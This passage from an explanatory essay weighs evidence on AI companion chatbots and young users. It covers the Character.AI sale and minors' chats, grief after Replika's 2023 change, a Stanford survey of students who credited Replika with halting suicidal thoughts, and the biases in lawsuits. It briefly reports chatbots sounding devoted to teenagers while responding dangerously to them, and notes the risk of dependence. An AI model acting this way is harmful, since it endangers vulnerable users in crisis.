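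Leaving out minors' accounts protects only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could have their chats transferred along with adults' chats. The buyer will also get the company's AI models, and Jones argues that Character.AI may have built these partly from data it had no right to collect. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built them.

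### Grief for a lost companion

Withdrawing an unsafe companion can hurt the people who feel closest to it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Many users felt their companion had become someone else. Those who perceived a greater change in its identity tended to mourn more and value the new version less. In further studies, companion users reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products.

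The grief is evidence of a real bond, but people also grieve for relationships that were bad for them, so it can't show that the lost companion was safe. Similarly, the #keep4o protest couldn't show that GPT-4o handled crises well. The research concerned adults, and Replika's change removed one feature rather than the whole companion, so a teenager who lost access to Character.AI might have grieved more or less than these users did. Still, the findings are a good reason to give young users notice and human support when a companion closes. They are also a reason to prevent dependence, because a company can change or close its product without the user's consent.

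### Users who say a chatbot saved them

Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) surveyed 1,006 students, all adults, who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve as much weight as the families' accounts. Even a simple program might help someone through a crisis by keeping them talking until the worst has passed.

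But the students couldn't know what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal crises often pass within hours or days, and the survey had no comparison group. It also left out anyone who had quit Replika in the first month and, like any survey, anyone who had died. The 3% therefore describes what committed users believed and doesn't measure the share of users whose lives a chatbot saves.

Lawsuits have the opposite bias. Families sue after something terrible has happened, so lawsuits leave out cases where a chatbot persuaded a child to call a helpline. Dividing 33 lawsuits by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would not give a rate of harm, because some of the claims may be wrong and many harms never reach a court. About a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some will die after good replies and others will survive after bad ones, so whether a user died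 or survived reveals little on its own about the chatbot's effect.

The cases are more useful as evidence of what a chatbot can do. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can sound devoted to a teenager and also respond dangerously to them. Measuring how often this happens would take random samples of conversations with signs of risk, and testing whether the chatbot made a difference would take randomised comparisons between versions of a model. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT to learn which one users like.
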